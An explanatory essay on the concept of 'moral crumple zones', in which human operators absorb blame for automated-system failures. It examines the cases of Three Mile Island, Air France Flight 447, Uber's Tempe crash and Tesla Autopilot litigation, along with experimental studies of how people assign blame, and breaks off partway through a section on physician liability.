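# Moral crumple zones and the failure of human-in-the-loop safeguards

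## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. Madeleine Clare Elish set out the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), an article in the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*. Her main cases are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of Air France Flight 447, and the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

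The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which is built to fold in a crash and absorb force that would otherwise reach the driver. In Elish's version, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure. People still think of the machine as sound, while the operator "becomes the faulty feature of the system".

Elish writes that an operator can become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally". Her definition refers to limited control rather than no control, so an operator can make a real mistake and still be a moral crumple zone if the blame is out of proportion to what that operator could see and do. Applying the term therefore requires a judgement about how the operator, the designers, the managers and the machine actually shared control, and people can disagree about that.

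### Where the term came from

Elish began by studying the autopilot in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), which traces how American courts, regulators and accident investigators dealt with automated flight. By 1947 a US military aircraft could cross the Atlantic by following instructions on punched cards while most of the crew, according to *Time* magazine, played cards and read books. Pilots nevertheless remained responsible for accidents. Federal rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld this.

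Elish and Hwang thought driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis, because existing law had accommodated the autopilot without much trouble. They were concerned that engineers and designers had been overlooked, and they wanted the law to treat a computer system as an extension of the people who built it.

That paper came out of the Data & Society Research Institute, whose *About Us* page describes it as an independent nonprofit that studies the social, political and economic implications of data-centric technologies, automation and AI. Elish then presented the argument at We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy. Her article's acknowledgements date the talk to 2015, but the announcement by the host, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, gives the date as Friday 1 April, which fits 2016. She posted a preprint, *Moral Crumple Zones*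 (2016), two days after that date. According to the conference abstract, she planned to include a case from automated warfare, but the 2019 article covers nuclear power, aviation and cars instead.

### What Elish does not claim

Elish's article is about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and sets aside theories of legal liability. She thinks these perceptions may influence the law through press coverage and official accident reports. She also suggests that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

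Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed a particular wrong sequence of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error as though it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The technician could have been blamed, since the typing helped cause the overdose. Yet patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* ran a 1986 headline blaming a "Computer Mistake".

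Elish suggests some reasons why blame went that way:

- The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had already put the fault on the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident.
- The technicians could not tell that anything had gone wrong, except from patients who reported pain. At Three Mile Island the operators knew the plant was in trouble, but lacked the information or authority to put it right.
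- The Therac-25 failed to do what its makers had designed it to do. In her nuclear and aviation cases the automation worked as designed, and the trouble lay in the design or in the way people and machine interacted.

These are sensible guesses from a handful of accidents, and she does not test them on a larger set.

She also insists that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. People can pick a scapegoat after any failure, with or without a machine, but a moral crumple zone arises from the way institutions set up automated systems. Aircraft certification is an example. Under the standards Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification does not cover the handover itself, which can go badly when a pilot who has been watching screens for hours has seconds to understand an emergency. Since the autopilot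 has met its standard, only the pilot can be judged to have failed, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

None of this is an argument against automation. Elish notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall.

### What is the human in the loop for?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can stop, what an automated system does. Some writers reserve the phrase for a person who takes part in each decision, and use "human on the loop" for a supervisor who watches the system and can step in. If a hiring program rejects applicants and nobody checks its decisions or oversees it, humans are off the loop.

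*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses "human in the loop" broadly enough to include supervisors, and does not require that the person be good at the job. Other legal scholars say that human involvement must be "meaningful" to count, so someone who rubber-stamps an algorithm's decisions is not in the loop. Crootof and colleagues chose the looser definition because the law regularly puts people into automated decisions without ensuring that they can do what is required of them. The looser definition is more useful here because it lets us ask how often a human in the loop has no influence, a case the strict definition rules out.

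They then ask what the person is there to do, and find that policymakers seldom spell it out. Their list, which they call illustrative, has nine purposes:

- to correct the system, whether it has made a plain mistake, given advice that does not fit the particular case, or reproduced a bias
- to act as a backstop when the automation breaks down, or to shut everything off in an emergency
- to give reasons for a decision, so that it has some legitimacy
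- to protect the dignity of the people it affects
- to carry liability or censure
- to serve as proof that someone has done something, or to stand in for other people and their values
- to slow the process down
- to keep a human job in existence
- to link the system to its users

Requiring a person to authorise an action can serve more than one purpose. A commander who must approve a target that an algorithm has picked may be there to catch a wrong target, to answer for the strike afterwards, or both.

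Only some of these purposes require the person to notice errors. Correction plainly does, and even there the results can be modest. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system that accused people of benefit fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its accusations wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong. (The reviewers may have helped, or they may have seen a different mix of cases.)

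A human reviewer can carry liability for a system's decisions without catching any of its errors. If an organisation only wants someone to answer for those decisions, a reviewer with twenty seconds per case serves that purpose as well as one with an hour. Whether the reviewer is a moral crumple zone depends on how much control the reviewer has over those decisions.

### Neighbouring terms

Several older and newer phrases cover nearby ground, and writers sometimes swap them freely.

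The "problem of many hands" is about how responsibility gets lost. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980 in connection with public officials, and in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to these barriers for machine learning and describes many hands as the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that many people caused. The concept of a moral crumple zone describes who absorbs the responsibility once such gaps in accountability have arisen, and Elish says outright that it does not explain why they arise. The problem of many hands can also occur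 without a moral crumple zone, since Nissenbaum's example of it was the Therac-25, a case in which Elish finds no moral crumple zone.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a deeper problem with learning machines, which he called a "responsibility gap". He argued that if neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible. In Elish's cases, designers, managers and regulators did have some control and could fairly have been held responsible, but the nearest operator was blamed.

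The most closely related term is "liability sponge." In her conference abstract, Elish gives the two terms as alternative names for the same thing. By 2019 she was using "liability sponges" for what human operators tend to become, and "moral crumple zone" for the larger pattern in which the structure of a system and the press coverage of its failures exploit that tendency. Elish's car analogy also conveys that the arrangement protects somebody or something else, which the sponge image does not.

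The later medical term "liability sink" extends the idea to law. It is named after the heat sink, the component that draws unwanted heat away from the rest of a machine. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) start from the same worry about the nearest human operator and ask what would happen in a British negligence claim. Under National Health Service guidance in England, a health professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for a decision made with AI support. If the AI's advice harmed a patient, the patient could seek compensation from the software company only by identifying and proving a defect in an opaque product, under a 1987 consumer protection statute that seems not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Suing over the doctor's negligence is cheaper and easier.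 The hospital, as employer, will normally pay, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault.

This mechanism differs from Elish's in that headlines play no part. The claimant need only believe that the doctor is the easiest person to sue, not that the doctor was the main culprit. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith similarly conclude that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be solely liable in negligence for harm caused by software defects. Both papers predict liability sinks from legal doctrine, but neither counts the doctors who have become one.

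### Misplaced blame and ineffective review

Elish's idea is essentially that blame falls on the wrong person. Whether that person's review makes the system safer is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse. Two invented cases show that blame can be misplaced even when the review works, and that the review can fail without blame being misplaced.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks the doses that a prescribing program proposes. In a year the program gets 100 doses wrong, and she stops 97 of them. Her review works very well, with a catch rate (the share of wrong items that a reviewer stops) of 97%. She misses the other three because the program has loaded another patient's weight, and her screen shows only that weight and a dose that fits it. One of the three patients dies. The hospital dismisses her, and the software company loses no customers. The blame is misplaced, because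 she had no way to see the error.

Suppose a bank employs a clerk to confirm the loan refusals that an algorithm issues. The clerk reviews 1,200 a day, at twenty seconds each, without access to the applicants' files. When auditors insert 20 refusals that are clearly wrong, the clerk confirms 19. This is nominal oversight, which exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome because the reviewer lacks time, information, skill or authority. But when the failure becomes public, the regulator fines the bank, newspapers blame the executive who set the quota, and nobody blames the clerk. The review is close to worthless, but the blame falls on those who had control.

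Ineffective review and misplaced blame often occur together, because a reviewer without time or information is likely to miss errors and does not deserve much blame for missing them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that such arrangements are prone to failures "often out of the humans' control" and says the law should avoid making the human a scapegoat. The two problems still have different remedies. Shifting legal liability to the software company would be fairer to the pharmacist but would not prevent any more wrong doses. Giving the clerk an hour per file would catch more bad refusals, but blaming the clerk for the rest would also become more plausible.

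The two claims also need different evidence. To show that blame is misplaced, we need to know whom the press, the public or a court held responsible, and how much control that person had. Evidence that review is ineffective has to include a catch rate, which accident reports cannot supply because they begin with an error that got through. No newspaper would report the pharmacist's 97 good catches. A commentary on AIhub makes this point against Elish, arguing that operators do a great deal of unseen corrective work that prevents most failures, and that the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. If that is right, a collection of famous accidents will make human reviewers look worse at their job than they are.

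## Who was blamed in the accidents behind the idea?

Operators took much of the early public blame in the three accidents that Elish relies on most. Later inquiries into Three Mile Island drew attention to the plant's design and management, though the story of operator error persisted. In May 2026 a French appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over Flight 447, and its presiding judge defended the pilots. In Arizona, only the safety driver has been criminally convicted over the Uber crash.

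### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. In Elish's account, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's water circulation. Within seconds, the automatic controls shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as designed. A relief valve also opened correctly to release pressure, but it then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through to replace it because a worker had left some valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

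The operators had many alarms but very little good information. No instrument showed them directly how much cooling water they had, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the pumps the automatic system had started. The reactor did not get enough cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

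Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to how little else the early coverage mentioned. Two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* was "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story that spring began with operators turning a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end. Reporters were working from press releases by the plant's management, the governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and both the management and the commission had decisions of their own to answer for. The managers had known for weeks that the pipe was giving trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. A commission official thought that valve maintenance was under-regulated across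 the industry.

The presidential commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979. It described the problems as systemic, criticised the prevailing "mindset", and recommended much more attention to how people and control systems work together. But it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish reads this sentence as praising the machine at the operators' expense. That reading may be too strong, since "human failures" could include those of managers and regulators, and the commission's criticism extended beyond the control room.

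The simpler version of the story lasted anyway. In a 1999 television documentary, a journalist who had covered the accident said that "the plant would have saved itself" if the operators had left the pumps alone. This supports Elish's claim that people can continue to blame operators after experts have offered a fuller explanation. Her evidence is a few headlines and quotations, though, and we can't tell from them how many people believed them.

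### Air France Flight 447

In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish called this crash the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. The courts have since moved further from blaming the operators in this case than in any of the others.

The aircraft was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Airbus planes fly most of the time under Normal Law, a mode in which the computer overrides any command that would cause a stall. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.) Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs airspeed readings, so it disconnected, and the plane switched to Alternate Law, which gives the pilots primary control and removes the protection against stalling.

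One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back on his stick, and the plane climbed and began to stall. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but he kept pulling back. At one point his colleague pushed forward. The sticks on an Airbus do not let either pilot feel what the other is doing, and neither man realised they were working against each other.

The stall warning then became misleading. The wing should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and it would stall at about 10. At 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid and the warning came back. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

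France's accident investigators reported in 2012 that the crash of Flight 447 had several causes, including the crew's training, their responses and the feedback they got from the aircraft. According to Elish, American coverage focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew that this type of pitot tube could ice up and had begun to replace it. Flight 447 still had the old tubes. The autopilot had handed over control as its certification required, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

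The criminal case took almost seventeen years. Investigating judges dropped it in August 2019, another panel sent it to trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023, according to the Paris Court of Appeal's chronology (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the trial judges found some errors of "imprudence" by the companies but no indisputable causal link to the crash. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal but appealed it ten days later. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

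The judges set out their findings in *Les fautes retenues* (2026) ("the faults found"). They held that Airbus had:

- failed to put a message on the cockpit display in the first seconds to explain what had gone wrong
- failed to introduce a stall recovery procedure before the accident, when experts believed that the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet
- kept the sensor fault in the category "major" instead of "hazardous", which would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft
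- delayed telling airlines what it knew about the fault

The judges found that Air France had not trained its crews for this kind of failure and had given too little weight to similar incidents that its own pilots reported in 2008 and 2009. They found that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. Both courts thought the companies had made mistakes, but they disagreed about whether those mistakes caused the deaths.

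Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash and broke any causal link to the company. The appeal judges rejected this and called Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", according to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*. They found that nobody had prepared the crew for an "extremely complex failure", though they did not rule out pilot error. Elish had judged the pilots more harshly, writing that they should have had the knowledge and time to fix a "relatively simple problem".

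The judgment supports Elish on who had control, and it counts against any claim that blame always stays with the operator. But the pilots died in the crash, so the court never had to choose between convicting them and convicting their employer, and the judgment can't safely be read as a decision in the pilots' favor. The ruling is also not final. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announces an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and stresses that the conviction contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France is also appealing. In Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*, a lawyer for the families said another full trial was possible, and analysts doubted that the ruling would change how regulators see the crash.

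### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gave its final account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sequence below combines that account with *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Times are in seconds before impact.

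- **5.6:** The system detects Herzberg. It goes on to change its classification of her several times, and each change resets the tracking of her movement, so it never correctly predicts her path.
- **1.5:** Herzberg is partly in the car's lane. The software treats her as a stationary object and plans to steer around her. Milliseconds later it classifies her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan.
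- **1.2:** The car is travelling at 40 mph. It slows gradually, because Uber has disabled emergency braking.
- **About 1:** Vasquez looks back at the road.
- **0.2:** The system alerts her that it is slowing down.
- **0.02:** She begins to steer. The car is still doing 39 mph.

Uber's developers had stopped their own software from making emergency manoeuvres because it behaved erratically. They had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber told investigators that these were incompatible with its system at the time. That left only Vasquez to brake in an emergency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The test unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan (Fortune, 2019).

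Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking away from the road for long periods, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. The authorities said she was streaming the television show *The Voice*. Her lawyers disputed this, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2023), saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, on her knee. She was looking at a screen in both accounts, and because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed them.

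The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the inattention that sets in when people watch a system that usually works. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

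Blame had moved to Vasquez long before that report. The first headlines were about the car ("Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona"). According to Elish, coverage turned to the driver within days, once footage from inside the car was public. Early on, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The company settled quickly with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that once Uber had put her in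 the car without a second employee, an accident was only a matter of time.

Of these cases, this one most strongly supports the claim that criminal blame stays with the operator. It is less clear that Vasquez had only limited control, since looking up would probably have been enough and she knew it was her job. But Uber decided to test on public roads with one driver and no emergency braking, and the NTSB described prolonged distraction as a "typical effect" of automation complacency. It seems reasonable to think that Vasquez was guilty of something but that it was unfair for her to be the only defendant.

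The crash is a much weaker fit for the other half of Elish's idea, that the operator shields the technology. Uber withdrew its test cars from Arizona and the governor barred it from resuming tests there. Other companies slowed their plans for driverless taxis. Blaming Vasquez may have spared Uber a prosecution, but the reputation of self-driving cars still suffered.

### Tesla's Autopilot in court

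Elish also worried about Tesla, whose Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. In her Slate essay, she described a Tesla that drove into a van parked on a European highway in 2016. The driver had expected the car to brake as it normally did, but Tesla said it had warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Prosecutors also blamed the driver in at least one later case. In 2022, according to Newsday, California prosecutors charged a man with vehicular manslaughter because his Tesla had run a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. It was thought to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated car.

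A civil case in Florida has gone differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

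Tesla argued at trial that McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). In August 2025 the jury found the company 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

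Tesla has appealed to a federal court, the Eleventh Circuit, where much of the argument is again about the driver. Tesla says his recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

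The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award against Tesla has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

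If the Florida verdict survives, it will weaken the claim that blame stays with the operator, but only partly, because the jurors still assigned the driver the larger share. They could divide responsibility by percentage, while the Arizona prosecutors could only decide whether to charge each party. The difference between the Florida verdict and the Arizona plea is therefore not evidence that public attitudes changed, because the two proceedings addressed such different questions.

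### Why did the Therac-25 technicians escape blame?

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose technicians escaped blame. She thinks this may be because the story broke only after a delay, because the technicians could not see the fault, or because the machine did not work as designed. We can roughly check these explanations against the other accidents.

The passage of time does not seem to be enough to keep operators from being blamed. The headlines blaming the Air France pilots that Elish quotes date from 2012, three years after the crash and after a full investigation. Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez ten months after the NTSB had published its criticisms of Uber. In both cases, a good deal was already known about the companies' part in the accident.

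A defect in the machine does not by itself make an accident a failure of design in Elish's sense. Uber's software was supposed to recognise pedestrians but did not recognise the one in Tempe. Disabling the braking was a deliberate choice, so the crash was partly a failure of design. But the misclassification looks more like the Therac-25's software error than like anything that happened at Three Mile Island.

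Whether the operator could have noticed the danger explains the blame better. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up, and McGee could have seen the parked SUV. Elish herself says that the Air France pilots had enough information to react. The Therac-25 technicians had almost no information to act on. If this explanation is right, part of the blame in these cases follows the sensible principle that we should expect more of people who had a chance to prevent the harm. Three Mile Island does not fit, because newspapers blamed the operators even though their instruments were misleading.

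### What can these cases show?

Elish picked famous accidents in which she saw the pattern, and she says she aimed to draw attention to it, not to offer new findings about the accidents. That is a fair way to introduce a concept, but it cannot establish how common moral crumple zones are, because we do not know how many accidents she could have picked in which the press immediately blamed the manufacturer. The Therac-25 is the only such case she discusses at any length.

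The operators also made real mistakes, which makes it harder to judge whether they were blamed too much. Operators at Three Mile Island switched off pumps that the reactor needed, a pilot on Flight 447 held the nose up in a stall, and Vasquez looked at a screen. A headline that blames any of them might reflect a bias in favour of machines or simply report the most obvious error. Showing that the blame was excessive requires saying how much would have been right, and experts who studied the same crash for years have disagreed about that, as the French courts did twice.

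Elish's discussion of Google's driverless cars shows how speculative these judgements can become. She recounts in Slate that when Google first published its cars' accident record in 2015, it attributed all 12 accidents to human drivers. Ten were rear-end collisions. She suggests that the cars may have driven so cautiously that people behind them misjudged what they would do. If so, those drivers were blamed for a shared failure. But she adds that rear-end collisions may simply be common on the stop-and-go streets of Palo Alto. We cannot tell which explanation is right without the rear-end collision rate for ordinary cars on the same roads.

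A proper count would start from a list of all accidents of one kind, such as every serious crash involving a partly automated car over ten years. Researchers would rate how much control each party had without knowing who was blamed. They would then record separately what the press, the investigators and the courts decided, and when, since the answer for Flight 447 would be different in 2012 and 2026. "Operator error" would be too coarse a category. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in aviation safety, who argued in 1974 that investigators should distinguish, for instance, pilot errors induced by the aircraft's design from those due to ignorance or deliberate bad practice.

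Even a good count would not separate the operators' mistakes from people's readiness to blame them. That requires an experiment in which people read about the same mistake and harm, and the researcher changes only whether a human or a machine was in control.

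## Do people blame the operator more than the machine or its makers?

People who read about a crash in which a driver and an automated car both made mistakes usually blame the driver more. The difference ranges from tiny to large, and it can disappear or reverse when only one of the two is at fault. Nearly all the evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories that volunteers read and judge.

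### When the driver and the car both fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five experiments with American participants. The experiments use stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars have a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who watches and should step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. The arrangement in which a machine drives and a human watches resembles Tesla's Autopilot.

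The stories come in two versions. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver steers toward a pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both are at fault. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver steers into a pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each caused the death, and the researchers pooled the two ratings.

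The first experiment had 786 participants. The table shows its average ratings for missed interventions, taken from the preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Blame for primary | Blame for secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
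| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants blamed the humans about equally whether they shared the car with a person or a machine, but blamed the machines 11 to 15 points less when they shared it with a human. This supports Elish's claim that the operator shields the technology. However, most of the blame the machines escaped in this experiment did not shift to the humans, whereas her metaphor suggests that the operator absorbs it.

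It isn't clear why. Participants rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so they weren't excusing the machine for being a worse driver. A second experiment asked some participants about the manufacturer instead of the car, and their ratings were similar, so doubt that a car can deserve blame probably isn't the reason either. Awad and Levine suggest that people may find a voluntary human act a more satisfying explanation of a death than a mechanical cause.

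The size of the gap also varies widely. The human got about 17 points more blame than the machine in the first two experiments and about 11 more in the fourth, which presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article. The fifth repeated the newspaper format with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap was under 3 points. Even that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and most demographic groups leaned the same way. But the best sample produced the smallest gap, and a difference that small is weak support for the paper's warning that juries will let manufacturers off.

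### Drivers with little chance to react

A human and a machine that make the same mistake may not have had the same chance to avoid it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people consider this when assigning blame. The study recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks.

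Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose car has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then encounters a situation it cannot handle and alerts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. In one story, Robyn has been watching the road. In the others, Robyn has been choosing a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

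Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take control. But these ratings had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn, and whether Robyn had picked up a distraction on purpose or drifted off made no clear difference. In the researchers' model, Robyn's responsibility was about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale.

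The paper's full title describes such crashes as ones that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid". This is the researchers' own judgement, based on studies of how badly people regain control from automation. The stories did not say the crash was unavoidable, and participants did not hear about those studies. Four in five participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car.

Many participants explained that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have supervised it. Someone who thinks this can blame Robyn precisely because reading the news slowed Robyn's reactions. The argument applies less well to a driver whose mind wandered, since nobody decides to daydream. The experiment therefore shows that people hold drivers to a very strict standard, but not that they would blame a driver they believed was helpless.

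### When do people blame the automation more?

Liu and Du found the opposite bias, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle’s automated system more than its driver*. Their participants read about crashes of cars that drive themselves under human supervision. When the automation caused the crash, participants blamed it and its manufacturer more than they blamed a driver who caused a similar crash. They also considered the crash caused by automation more severe and thought its victim should get more compensation, whether the victim was injured or killed. Liu and Du suggest that such crashes provoke stronger negative feelings, which increase blame.

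Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether only the machine was at fault or a human should also have caught its failure. In the second case, people can also blame the human, whom they can more easily imagine doing better. Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, studied crashes of this kind and found that people held the test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, though they did not clear the manufacturer. Peng Liu, who led the study that found a bias against automation, is also an author of this one.

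This cannot be the whole explanation. Only one driver was at fault in Awad and Levine's "bad intervention" stories too, yet participants in the first experiment blamed a machine that made a mistake (84) about as much as a human who did (87). The wording of the stories or the choice of participants may explain the rest.

Earlier studies cited by Beckers and colleagues found that people also moved responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or switch to override it. But participants in Awad and Levine's second experiment still gave a blame score of 33 out of 100 to the occupant of a fully automated car that hit a pedestrian, though the occupant could do nothing to prevent it. They gave 36 to the maker of an ordinary car whose human driver hit a pedestrian, so they may just be reluctant to give anyone involved a score near zero.

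### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 laypeople to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one of the cases, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version, but the share of jurors who sided with the plaintiff depended on what they heard about an AI:

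- **No mention of AI:** just over 56%
- **The AI also missed the bleed:** 50%
- **The AI found the bleed:** nearly 75%
- **The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong:** about 33%

These results give radiologists a reason to agree with the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks an alert is a false alarm. If she overrules it and is wrong, the alert becomes evidence against her. No jury gives her credit for being right, because then there is no injured patient and no lawsuit. Following the alert is safer for her, though it may mean an unnecessary test for the patient. This pressure does some good when the AI is right, but it also discourages her from correcting the AI's errors, which is a problem for a hospital that relies on her to catch them. Bernstein and colleagues studied jurors, so we can only infer that radiologists change their readings for this reason.

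A follow-up used the same hypothetical case, according to Penn State, but the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always rejected the alert. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, while 53% faulted one who read it twice. Jurors apparently give some credit for visible effort, even when it does not help the patient.

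Experiments on treatment decisions found weaker pressure to agree with the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of about 2,000 Americans to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. In each scenario, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a much higher one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it and 4.55 when the AI had recommended the higher dose.

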